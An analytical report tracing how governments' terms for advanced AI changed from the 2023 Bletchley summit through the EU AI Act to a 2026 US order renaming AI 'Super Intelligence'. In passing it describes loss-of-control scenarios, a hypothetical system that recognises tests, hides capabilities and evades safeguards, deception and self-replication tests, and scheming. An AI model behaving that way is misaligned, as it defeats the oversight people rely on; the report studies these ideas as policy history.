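# How governments' words for rapid AI progress changed, from Bletchley in 2023 to the end of 2026

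## The terms, the kinds of official text and the test for a cause

Governments changed their vocabulary for artificial intelligence (AI) several times between the end of 2023 and the end of 2026. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union sent delegations to Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. They agreed a short text on the risks of "frontier" AI, chiefly the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump told American agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", a change that applied the new term to all AI and not only the most capable models. He did so in an executive order that the White House posted as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026).

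The terms AGI, superintelligence, loss of control and automated AI research also came up in between. Some appeared in laws and declarations, others only in speeches. They have different origins and imply different things about how fast AI will progress, so a switch from one to another may mean that a government's view of the technology changed, or only that someone else wrote the text.

### The terms and what they imply about speed

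The policy meaning of frontier AI dates from July 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) used the term for "highly capable foundation models" that could have capabilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. (Developers train a foundation model on broad data and can then adapt it to many tasks.) Its examples include helping a non-expert make a new biological weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. Some of the paper's 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

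The word "could" lets that definition cover models before anyone knows whether they have such capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues wanted rules to apply that early because dangerous abilities can appear without warning and testers can miss them. They did not think the models on the market in mid-2023 had such capabilities. They left out narrow systems, such as a model that searches for toxic compounds, because they thought more targeted rules suited those better. They conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a regulator to use, and suggested a very large amount of training computation as a first, rough way of identifying the models it covered.

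For the summit that autumn, the British government kept the term "frontier AI" but no longer required a model to be dangerous. Its definition, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, covers highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". A model that matches the best but could do no serious harm therefore fits the British definition but not the white paper's. From here on, this report uses the British definition, which compares a model with the best of its day. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), an expert report from a China-based organisation, extends the term to agents, groups of agents and robots built on frontier models. It sets no threshold of computation and treats the boundary as one that moves with the technology.

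Because the boundary moves, "frontier AI" refers to systems of very different ability in a 2023 text and a 2026 text, and the constant phrase hides the change. The term also doesn't indicate how fast AI is advancing. The 2023 white paper associated it with unpredictability, which is a different claim from rapid progress, though the two often appear together.

General-purpose AI means AI that can do many different tasks. It is the preferred term in the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on the subject, and in the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment that governments commissioned after Bletchley. Anderljung and colleagues avoided the term to prevent confusion with the European legislation, and described frontier AI as a narrower class of general-purpose AI. The term describes the breadth of a system's abilities without committing its user to a view about danger or pace,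 which is probably part of its appeal to lawyers.

The term AGI, artificial general intelligence, implies a forecast. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997, and the researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel brought it into wider use in the 2000s. It means AI about as capable as people across most or all cognitive work, but definitions differ considerably. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which makes the definition depend on the labour market as well as on cognitive ability. Every definition sets a level of capability, which raises the question of when AI will reach it. A government that writes "AGI" into a document has accepted that such a level exists and that AI may reach it soon enough to plan for. Many specialists reject one or both of these ideas.

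Superintelligence is further along the same scale. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. The modern definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who described superintelligence in a 1998 paper and then in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, a news report on the American order, gives the popular version, in which AGI equals people and superintelligence surpasses them in every domain.

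Good also argued that progress would be fast, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and those could design still better ones. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". The loop is now called recursive self-improvement, a term the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky did much to popularise in the 2000s.

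Whether the loop explodes depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last, which Good left out. Suppose a laboratory needs twelve months to build a system that doubles the speed of its research. If each further doubling takes the same amount of work, the next arrives after six months, the one after that in three, and infinitely many fit within two years. If each doubling takes twice the work of the one before, every doubling takes twelve months and growth is exponential. If each takes three times the work, the gaps lengthen to 18 months and then 27. Bostrom allowed for this range, with the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence possibly taking decades, months or hours. So a person can expect recursive self-improvement and still expect slow progress.

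Automated AI research is a more modest idea than recursive self-improvement. It means AI systems doing some or all of the work of developing further AI systems. No one person coined the term. A company whose models write most of its code while people choose the research questions has automated part of the work, but this is not recursive self-improvement. These two terms are the only ones here that include a reason why progress might speed up, so whether an official text uses them is more informative than whether it uses a vaguer phrase such as "rapid advances".

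Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The worry dates back at least to 1951, when Alan Turing said we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Good made his own argument conditional on the machine being docile enough to be kept in check. The term doesn't specify how fast control is lost, which could happen in an afternoon or gradually over years of delegation. Governments have often used milder phrases, such as "unintended issues of control" at Bletchley.

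In practice people used these words loosely, above all in 2023. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), a paper of policy proposals for the Bletchley summit, introduced "Frontier AI" as another name for advanced AI, then listed AGI, human-level machine intelligence, artificial superintelligence and superhuman AI as names for what the companies were trying to build. Miotti and Wasil thought "godlike AI" was more apt, a phrase from Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British government's AI taskforce. They worked at Control AI, a campaign group that wanted world leaders to acknowledge a risk of human extinction. Blurring the terms helped their case because it presented the models of 2023 and a hypothetical superintelligence as stages of the same development. The paper still shows which terms were in use when the summit's drafters chose "frontier", which was about the least committal of them.

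In the American executive order, whose full text is in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, "Super Intelligence" means whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. According to a legal note, Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, that is any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. That definition covers spam filters. Journalists noticed the clash with the research term at once. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out that the president was borrowing an existing term of art, and Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) made the same complaint in its headline. The research term is "superintelligence", one word in lower case, while "Super Intelligence", or "SI", is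 the American executive branch's name for all AI. An agency that writes about "SI" after September 2026 is therefore not claiming that machines outthink people or soon will.

### How officials make each kind of text, and whom it binds

A summit declaration is a non-binding text that governments negotiate line by line. Any of them can refuse to sign, so each has something close to a veto over single words. If one government wants "AGI" in the text, another may think the concept confused, a third may fear that the word will frighten investors or justify controls on its companies, and a fourth may have no settled view and not want to form one during the talks. The chair can fight for the word and risk losing a signature, or find a phrase that each government can read in its own way. The second is nearly always easier. This is why such documents contain hedged wording, such as the promise by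 the Bletchley signatories, who included both China and the United States, to act "as appropriate" and in the light of "national circumstances".

The absence of a contested word from a declaration is therefore poor evidence about what governments believed, while its presence is better evidence because every signatory had to accept it. Smaller groups can usually say more. For example, on the second day at Bletchley, leaders of ten countries and the EU, without China, joined ten companies in a separate statement about working together to test the next generation of models for risks, including risks to national security. The UK government also published this statement in 2023.

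In a speech, by contrast, no foreign delegation can strike a word out. A minister who wants to say "superintelligence" has to persuade only a speechwriter and perhaps a cautious adviser, so contested words tend to appear in speeches first. But speeches carry less weight, because they bind nobody and the speaker's successor can ignore them.

Statutes are legally binding and their definitions decide who has duties, so legislators need terms that a court can apply to a particular company and model. That favours "general-purpose AI model" over "superintelligence". In the US Congress, a single member can introduce a bill and most bills never become law, so the wording of a bill that has only been introduced is good evidence of what its sponsors think, but of little else.

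An American executive order is a directive from the president to officials in the executive branch, as Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* explains, and is much narrower than a law, though it can look like one. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), advised its clients that the renaming order, for example, changes no statute, puts no obligation on private parties and carries no penalty, and that only Congress can alter the legal definition of artificial intelligence. The order still had a quick effect inside the government, where the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, soon announced that it was updating its communications. As with a speech, one person settles the wording of an order, but an order can also change what thousands of officials write, and the next president can undo it just as quickly.

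A president's words can fall far short of law. In late November 2026, Trump posted that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, would make the new term mandatory. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), the commission's staff could issue guidance and question companies about their filings, but a binding rule would probably need formal rulemaking with an analysis of costs and benefits, and could be challenged on free-speech grounds.

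Papers from ministries and agencies rank below rules. They state what a government intends, need approval only from within that government, and create no duties. In *A pro innovation approach to AI regulation government response*, the UK government imposed no binding requirements on developers of "highly capable general-purpose AI", but argued for introducing them at some future date.

Scientific reports are different again because experts decide the wording. They can define AGI, disagree about it in print and cite evidence that would embarrass a delegation. Their reports do not state any government's position, even where governments paid for the work or officials took part. The World Internet Conference attaches this disclaimer to its report of November 2026, which lists loss of control over highly autonomous systems among the catastrophic risks. Contributors came from Huawei, Alibaba and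 a research academy under China's industry ministry, as well as from Cambridge and Southampton. The report's use of "loss of control" shows that people from these institutions could agree to print the phrase, but it does not make the phrase a term of Chinese policy.

### When an event counts as a cause

Something striking happens in AI nearly every month, so nearly every official document comes soon after some event that might explain its wording. The evidence that an event caused a change of wording is therefore weak if only the dates fit. It is moderate if officials cite the event elsewhere, such as in an interview about the same policy, and strong if the text or the people who drafted it name the event.

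The renaming order shows how the grades work. Its stated reason is that today's frontier systems far exceed what the field's founders imagined when they chose the name "artificial intelligence", and it mentions no particular model, incident or poll. The Hindustan Times gave another motive, that Trump wanted to repair AI's poor public image, and cited a Quinnipiac University poll in which 73% of respondents said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. That is plausible, but it is the newspaper's own interpretation, so it is weak evidence that the public backlash caused the renaming. Business Today quotes Trump telling reporters that "Artificial Intelligence is like fake news", which suggests that he disliked the sound of "artificial". That would count as moderate evidence of a motive, but it doesn't link the renaming to any event.

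Even strong evidence can mislead, because drafters may name a flattering cause and omit the real one. The test is also harder for declarations to pass than for other texts, because an incident at one country's company is the kind of detail its delegation will want removed. For a declaration, a minister's later remarks may be the best evidence available.

Wording can also change because the kind of text changes, with no event behind it. A speech given six months after a declaration will use bolder words, and a reader may credit them to whatever happened in between, when a speech would have been bolder anyway. A new government or a new summit host can have the same effect. Twenty-nine parties had to accept the Bletchley declaration, whereas one man signed the American order, so some of the difference between "frontier AI" and "Super Intelligence" comes from the kind of text. Finding out how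 much is left for events to explain requires comparing the order with earlier American orders and the declaration with later declarations.

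## Autumn 2023: "frontier AI" and unpredictable capabilities at Bletchley

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model on the market, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter whose signatories asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In April the investor Ian Hogarth wrote an essay for the Financial Times about the race to "God-like AI". On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement in which researchers and the heads of leading laboratories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About a week later Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, announced that Britain would hold a summit. Also in June, the British government put Hogarth in charge of its new Foundation Model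 Taskforce. By September the taskforce had a new name, the Frontier AI Taskforce.

The dates fit in every case, so a better test is whether officials mentioned the event when they wrote about the policy, and they did mention GPT-4. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper published the week before the summit, used it to show how fast the field was moving. On calculus questions, GPT-3.5 scored below most people, while GPT-4, which followed within months, scored around the human median. *Frontier AI* also acknowledged that current abilities had "appeared faster than we expected". The Bletchley declaration names no model, so this is only moderate evidence that GPT-4 prompted its language about rapid and uncertain change.

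Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, quoted the extinction statement at the Royal Society on 26 October and added that when so many of the biggest developers warn of such risks, leaders have a responsibility to act. This is strong evidence that the statement influenced the speech, and moderate evidence that it influenced the declaration, which belonged to the same policy. But Sunak had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, six days before the statement came out, and Downing Street's account of the meeting already listed existential threats among the topics. The statement may only have given him a quotation for a worry he had heard from some of its signatories. It also doesn't contain the word "frontier", so it can't explain the use of that word.

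British officials had noticed the pause letter, since it appears as background in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), a report from the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises ministers. The letter contained the phrase "loss of control", and a roundtable at the summit discussed a possible pause. But nobody drafting the summit's texts credited the letter with either, so the evidence that it shaped their wording is weak. The evidence is also weak for Hogarth's essay. The government hired Hogarth, who had popularised the phrase "God-like", but then used a much milder phrase. "God-like" appears in neither Sunak's speech nor the discussion paper.

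The renaming of the taskforce helps date the British switch to "frontier". The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* (2023), published on 25 September, lists frontier AI among its subjects, so the word was on the agenda well before the delegations arrived. Anderljung and colleagues had published their white paper in July, the same month that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. British officials probably picked up the word from these researchers and companies, but the only evidence for that is the dates.

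### The wording of the declaration

The declaration's definition of the frontier repeats the British one almost word for word, but adds "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm" to general-purpose models that match or exceed the best of the day. A model that can do little besides design proteins could therefore count. The addition was not necessarily a concession, because the British discussion paper had already included narrow AI with dangerous capabilities in the summit's scope, with bioengineering models as its example. The paper excluded low-risk narrow systems and foundation models that lagged behind the frontier.

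The definition contains no number and names no company or country. That was useful in a text for both the United States and China. Most of the leading developers were American, and on 17 October the United States had tightened its controls on exporting AI chips to China. A threshold measured in computation would have raised that dispute at the summit. A comparison with "today's most advanced models" avoided it, and also meant that delegations didn't have to agree on where AI was heading. This is an inference from the wording and the circumstances, not based on a drafter's explanation.

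The text the UK government published attributes substantial risks to intentional misuse or to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase that EU legislators later reused. "Issues of control" is broader than "loss of control", which names a specific outcome. It covers both a chatbot that ignores its instructions and a system that nobody can switch off, so a government that thought the second case was science fiction could sign with the first in mind.

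The words "human intent" also leave open whose intent. Safety researchers often speak of aligning AI with human values, which raises the question of who chooses those values. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI*, a GO-Science annex to the discussion paper, called this a key question for the future. The US and Chinese governments weren't going to settle it at a two-day summit, but each could read "intent" as meaning its own.

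The declaration says such issues arise partly because the capabilities of frontier models "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". A signatory could easily accept this admission of ignorance whether it expected progress to stall or machines to match people within five years. The admission also gave the governments a reason to support research, which was what they were prepared to do.

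The declaration covers only what was hard to predict, while the discussion paper also explains what developers could predict. They had found "scaling laws", regularities that let them forecast how well a model would predict the next word of a text, given the computation and data used to train it. A model's average score across many tests also improved fairly smoothly with size. But nobody could reliably forecast which particular skills, including dangerous ones, a larger model would gain. Some skills had shown no improvement up to a certain size and then improved suddenly, though researchers disagreed about how to interpret these cases.

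The Bletchley Declaration refers to "the rapid and uncertain rate of change of AI" and, in the same sentence, to an "acceleration of investment in technology" rather than of AI itself. It does not suggest that AI might contribute to its own progress, and it does not mention AGI, superintelligence or automated AI research. The signatories accepted the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but did not use the words "existential" or "extinction".

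The UK government, as host, described the risks of frontier AI in stronger terms than the declaration did. Its press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), said frontier AI is "where we face the most urgent and dangerous risks". The declaration says that "particular safety risks" arise at the frontier but does not rank them as the most urgent or dangerous, and an earlier paragraph calls bias, privacy and deceptive content critically important too. The press release also quotes a spokesperson for the French presidency, who welcomed work on the risks that "certain" frontier models "could" cause.

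### What British officials wrote on their own

The UK government's discussion paper carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the government as a whole. Its reviewers included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, who both take catastrophic risk seriously, and Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI. Even so, the paper uses "loss of control" as the heading for one of its three groups of risks and describes two ways it might happen.

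In the first, people hand over more and more decisions because AI is cheaper or better at them, until taking control back becomes too difficult. This can happen without any developer intending it. In the second, AI systems act to increase their own influence. A system would need a disposition to do this, either from someone's instructions or from training that gave it a goal nobody wanted, and enough ability to overcome countermeasures. The officials found only early signs of the relevant abilities. Models could keep up a lie in simple deception games. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a model that had a built-in opinion, and many moved towards that opinion. No system could yet copy itself and adapt on its own across the internet. The officials called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

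They also wrote that scientists were already using models to produce training data, write code and even improve the design of other models, although AI research remained "mostly non-automated". They warned that more automation might speed up progress significantly and leave less time to prepare. This gives a reason to expect acceleration, whereas the declaration only describes change as fast.

The main text of the paper discusses "advanced general-purpose AI agents" and does not use the term AGI. It describes these agents as highly autonomous systems that "can perform most economically valuable tasks better than human experts". This is very nearly the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which the paper cites in a footnote, so the officials knew the standard definition. They also gave forecasts for a similar concept, human-level machine intelligence. In some surveys of machine-learning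 researchers, the median respondent put the chance of it arriving by 2035 above 10%.

GO-Science, the UK government's science office, used the term AGI but concluded that a focus on the concept "may not be productive". Its annex, also not a statement of policy, has a section on the emergence of AGI. The experts its staff consulted gave arrival dates from 2025 to 2070, or never, and several people at frontier laboratories thought some form of AGI possible within five to ten years. GO-Science pointed out that many of those who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in saying so. Its main objection to the concept was that risk depends on what a model can do and how people use it, not on the breadth of tasks at which it matches a person. A future model that far surpassed people at some tasks but lagged at others could be very dangerous, even though most experts wouldn't call it AGI.

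This is a good argument about how to assess a single model, but it works less well for the pace of progress. A system that can do almost any cognitive task can also do AI research, so breadth matters a great deal there. GO-Science's fourth scenario for 2030 describes such a system. A company launches a service it calls AGI, and the evidence seems to support the claim. Cautious tests suggest that the system may be able to improve itself. Evaluators worry that it recognises tests and so hides things, and that it could evade its safeguards and carry out its own training runs. Some researchers fear "uncontrolled development of a superintelligence". This scenario, which officials published within a week of the summit, contains all the explicit ideas missing from the declaration.

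GO-Science presented the AGI scenario as one of five, not as a forecast. In another, "AI Disappoints", progress slows and investors move their money to fusion energy and quantum computing. In its fuller report of January 2024, GO-Science scored the scenarios from 1 to 5 for capability, giving two of them a 5 and "AI Disappoints" a 1. The report's summary of the AGI scenario uses the phrase "systems with high general capability" instead of "AGI", evidently following GO-Science's own advice about the term.

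Ministers went further in speeches. LBC's *There is a risk humans could lose control of AI machines* (2023) reports that Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the summit would address the danger of "losing control of the machines". Sunak went further still on 26 October, when he described a remote but extreme possibility that people might lose all control of the kind of AI "sometimes referred to as 'super intelligence'". He meant the research term "superintelligence", though the official transcript prints it as two lower-case words. His phrase "sometimes referred to as" presented the term as other people's, and he told people almost immediately not to lose sleep over the risk.

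Sunak also argued, though the declaration does not, that it made little sense to write laws for a technology nobody yet fully understood. Britain would instead set up an institute to test models. Calling AI hard to predict suited Sunak, who wanted to take the risk seriously without regulating, but a government that expected AI to surprise it could as easily have concluded that it needed emergency powers.

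On the first day of the summit, delegates split into roundtables, and the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) collects the eight chairs' summaries. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the session on unpredictable leaps in capability. His summary says that frontier systems' abilities are already far beyond what many people predicted a few years earlier, and that future systems will very likely keep surprising us. One reason it gives is that models can gain abilities by connecting to other systems, in too many combinations for anyone to anticipate before release.

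Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired a session titled "Risks from Loss of Control over Frontier AI". She reported that the systems of 2023 were relatively easy to control, because they needed prompting, usually failed at long plans and could do little in the real world, but that future models would probably improve in all three respects. The group considered tighter restrictions on some frontier development, "or potentially even a pause". She also reported that there was insufficient evidence to rule out an existential threat from future frontier AI, in a sentence that matches one in GO-Science's annex almost word for word. British officials probably supplied some of the text, so the summaries are a good record of British thinking but a less certain one of what the other participants said.

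Not everyone at the summit welcomed this emphasis. The summary of a fourth session, led by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, applies the phrase "existential threat" to what frontier AI was already doing to democracy and human rights. Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reports similar complaints from experts, who thought the government cared too much about speculative catastrophes and too little about existing harms. Britain could have lost support among these critics, as well as among cautious governments, if the declaration had talked plainly about superintelligence.

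On 2 November, the UK government published its own account of the meeting, the *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). It reported that participants found the potential harms from "misuse, loss of control, and the potential for leaps in capability" particularly pressing. A day earlier, 29 parties had agreed on the phrase "issues of control", but Britain, writing alone as chair, returned to the familiar "loss of control".

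### Two texts of 30 October

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, published a code of conduct on 30 October, two days before the summit (European Commission, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems*, 2023). The code, titled *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, gives voluntary guidance to developers of "the most advanced AI systems", including the most advanced foundation models. The G7 used "advanced" for much the same systems that the British called "frontier".

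The G7 code's list of risks for developers to watch for includes models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models", as quoted in Information Age's *G7 warns of AI self replication risk*. This is an early reference to AI building AI in a text that several governments negotiated. Information Age read the code as tacitly endorsing the view that AI threatens humanity's existence. That seems too strong, because asking a company to check for a danger implies nothing about how likely the danger is. The line puts training other models next to self-replication, which suggests that the G7 was worried about systems spreading beyond anyone's supervision rather than about the speed of progress. The British discussion paper, published a few days earlier, was clearer that automated research could make progress faster. The code doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, and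 its closest reference to loss of control is self-replication.

On the same day, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The UK government listed it among the national frameworks that participants described at Bletchley. The order put duties on private companies, unlike the renaming order of 2026. Biden used the Korean War-era Defense Production Act to require developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety test results.

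His term, "dual-use foundation model", borrows from export control, where "dual-use" describes goods with both civilian and military uses. The definition covers models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that perform well, or could easily be made to, at tasks that seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples, which are helping non-experts to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. These are so close to the examples in the July white paper that the order's drafters had probably read it. The order therefore covers loss of control in substance, and it also required companies to report any tests for self-replication. It does not mention AGI, superintelligence or automated AI research.

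Officials needed a rule that they could apply to a particular model, so the order set a provisional threshold. A company had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, so the general threshold was about five times higher and probably above every existing model. GO-Science's annex forecast that the laboratories' next models would need roughly ten times the computation of their current ones. On that basis, GPT-4's successor would use about 2 × 10²⁶ operations and exceed the threshold. Although the threshold was expressed as a neutral count of operations, it made sense only to someone who expected much larger models soon.

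A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as algorithms improve. The British discussion paper cites research suggesting that better algorithms roughly halve the computation needed for a given result each year. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model after three years with an eighth of the computation, or 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, which is well below the threshold. Biden's order addressed this by requiring the Commerce Department to update the technical conditions regularly. The British definition needs no such updates because it always compares models with the best ones of the day, but no company could use it to find out whether it had a legal duty.

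### Why the declaration was the mildest text

The discussion paper and its annex, Sunak's speech, the code, the order and the declaration all came out within about nine days. Sunak said "super intelligence" on a Thursday, and the governments agreed on "issues of control" the following Wednesday. The wording changed because more people had to approve it, not because of a new model or accident in those days. All seven G7 members and the EU accepted a line about models "training other models" on the Monday, then signed the declaration without it at Bletchley on the Wednesday. The declaration is therefore not evidence that governments in 2023 hadn't yet thought of loss of control or automated AI research.

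British officials mostly left AGI out of their own papers, which makes it harder to say that other delegations kept it out. Britain's 2021 national AI strategy had said that the government took the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI seriously. But by October 2023 GO-Science thought the concept unhelpful, and the discussion paper avoided addressing it directly. No foreign government was involved in either case. The British may never have proposed the term at Bletchley. The same goes for superintelligence, which officials used in one imagined scenario and the prime minister used in one heavily qualified sentence.

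The evidence for dilution is much stronger for "loss of control", because the British used that phrase, or something close to it, in nearly everything they wrote alone, both before the declaration and the day after it. It is not known whose objection they were accommodating. China is the obvious guess, and Sunak had to defend inviting it at all, but the Chinese academic Yi Zeng had signed the extinction statement in May. Although an academic doesn't speak for his government, his presence suggests that Beijing did not regard the whole subject as taboo. India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria also attended, and any of them could also have preferred "issues", since governments concerned with access to AI and the digital divide might have seen a text about machines escaping control as a distraction.

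## 2024: Seoul, the EU AI Act and an American call to race for AGI

South Korea and Britain held the second summit, partly online, on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after Bletchley. On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU agreed that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists ways this could happen: getting round safeguards, manipulation, deception, and "autonomous replication and adaptation" without explicit human permission. The phrase "loss of control" had been dropped at Bletchley, but India, Kenya and Nigeria, which all attended that summit, signed the more specific Seoul text.

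Testers use that last phrase to describe a system that copies itself to other computers, gets money or computing power to keep running, and deals with obstacles as they come up. Researchers at ARC Evals, the American testing group now called METR, used it in 2023 when they gave language-model agents twelve tasks of this sort. The agents managed only the easiest. A list of behaviours gives testers something to measure, unlike the governments' agreement at Bletchley that capabilities were hard to predict.

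The ministers more or less explained this themselves. Just before the passage on oversight, they wrote that assessing risk may involve "defining and measuring" dangerous capabilities. They also planned to work out the thresholds at which risks would become severe, ideally in time for the next summit in France. This is strong evidence that they wanted wording they could use in tests. Because they named no model or incident, there is no such evidence that an event prompted the wording.

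For chemical and biological weapons, the ministers mentioned only a model's capability to help, because a person supplies the intention. For evading oversight they also mentioned "propensity", because a model might do that without being asked. Testers measure capability by trying to get the model's best performance, but to measure propensity they have to find out what it does unprompted, which is harder if the model can tell that it is being tested.

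The ministers described a form of loss of control without using the phrase, and they did not mention AGI, superintelligence or automated AI research. They accepted a role in setting up frameworks for managing risk, but only for "commercially or publicly available" frontier models, which would exclude a model that a company kept for its own research.

### What the leaders and the companies signed

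The day before, at the AI Seoul Summit, the leaders of ten countries and the EU had adopted the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The declaration mentions AI's "unprecedented advancements" and the particular responsibility of organisations that develop frontier AI, but it names no dangerous behaviour and uses none of the other four terms that this report follows.

The leaders' text said less than the ministers', even though it had fewer signatories, all of them American allies and partners. This is probably because the two texts had different purposes. The leaders were widening the summit's subject from safety to include innovation and inclusivity, and they referred to other documents, such as the G7's code, for detail. China signed neither text, so its absence can't explain the difference between them. It may help explain why the ministers could go further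 than Bletchley, but Brazil is also missing from their list.

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu, made their own promises, which the British and Korean governments announced. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archive copy of the text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the French summit and to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable". If it could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

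The companies named no behaviours, so each could choose which ones to measure. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expressed regret that they had left out scheming (a model hiding its aims from its developers), alignment and control. It also argued for covering internal deployment, because a lot of the risk might come from laboratories using AI "internally to do AI development". That was a reasonable complaint, and at least one signatory had already considered the issue. Four days before the summit, Google DeepMind had published a framework covering four kinds of dangerous capability, including machine-learning research.

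### The European route: "systemic risk"

The EU's member states gave the AI Act final approval on 21 May, the same day as the leaders' session in Seoul, and it came into force on 1 August. The Act defines a "general-purpose AI model" as one that displays "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many other products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 112*. The definition leaves out models that developers use only for research or prototyping before putting them on the market, much the same gap as in the ministers' statement.

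Within that class, the legislators put heavier duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". "Systemic risk" was a banking term that the EU had already applied to very large online platforms in 2022. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* gives two ways for a model to qualify. Either it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, or it has a significant effect on the European market because of its reach. Under the second test, which the British definition lacks, a model could count because very many people use it, even if it isn't at the frontier.

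Under Article 51 of the Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its provider must then tell the EU's AI Office within two weeks. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* explains that this duty can begin before training ends, because companies plan their computation in advance. The threshold mainly determines who has the burden of proof, since the provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can put a model below the threshold into the same class.

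The European threshold is a tenth of the one in President Biden's 2023 order. If the computation used to train the largest models grows about fourfold a year, roughly the trend the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024, it grows tenfold in about 20 months. Outside estimates suggest that GPT-4's training had already used about twice the European threshold, and in July 2024 Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for its largest Llama 3.1 model. So the European threshold, unlike the American one, already covered products on sale.

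The behaviours appear in recital 110, part of the preamble that explains the Act's purpose. *Recital 110*, as published by the European Commission, says that "international approaches" have identified a series of risks, then repeats other people's wording, some of it exactly. The G7 had itself adapted part of its list from voluntary commitments that the White House had agreed with American AI companies in July 2023.

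| Earlier wording | Later wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023: models that "make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'" | G7 code, October 2023: "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" | The G7 added "training other models" |
| G7 code, October 2023: as above | European Commission, recital 110: the same words | Nothing |
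| Bletchley declaration, November 2023: "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | European Commission, recital 110: the same words | Nothing |
| Bletchley declaration, November 2023: "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" | Mishcon de Reya, recital 111: "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models" | "Recorded" suggests a measurement |
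| Bletchley declaration, November 2023: as above | AGORA, company commitments, May 2024: "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" | "Today's" dropped out |
| Biden's order, October 2023: "evasion of human control or oversight" | AI Seoul Summit, ministers, May 2024: "evade human oversight" | "Control" dropped out |

The evidence that the G7 and Bletchley texts shaped the recital is strong, because the legislators acknowledged foreign sources and the wording matches. The recital's phrase "the ways in vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use can be enabled" is missing the word "which" after "ways in", apparently because someone reworded the G7's sentence about cyberattacks.

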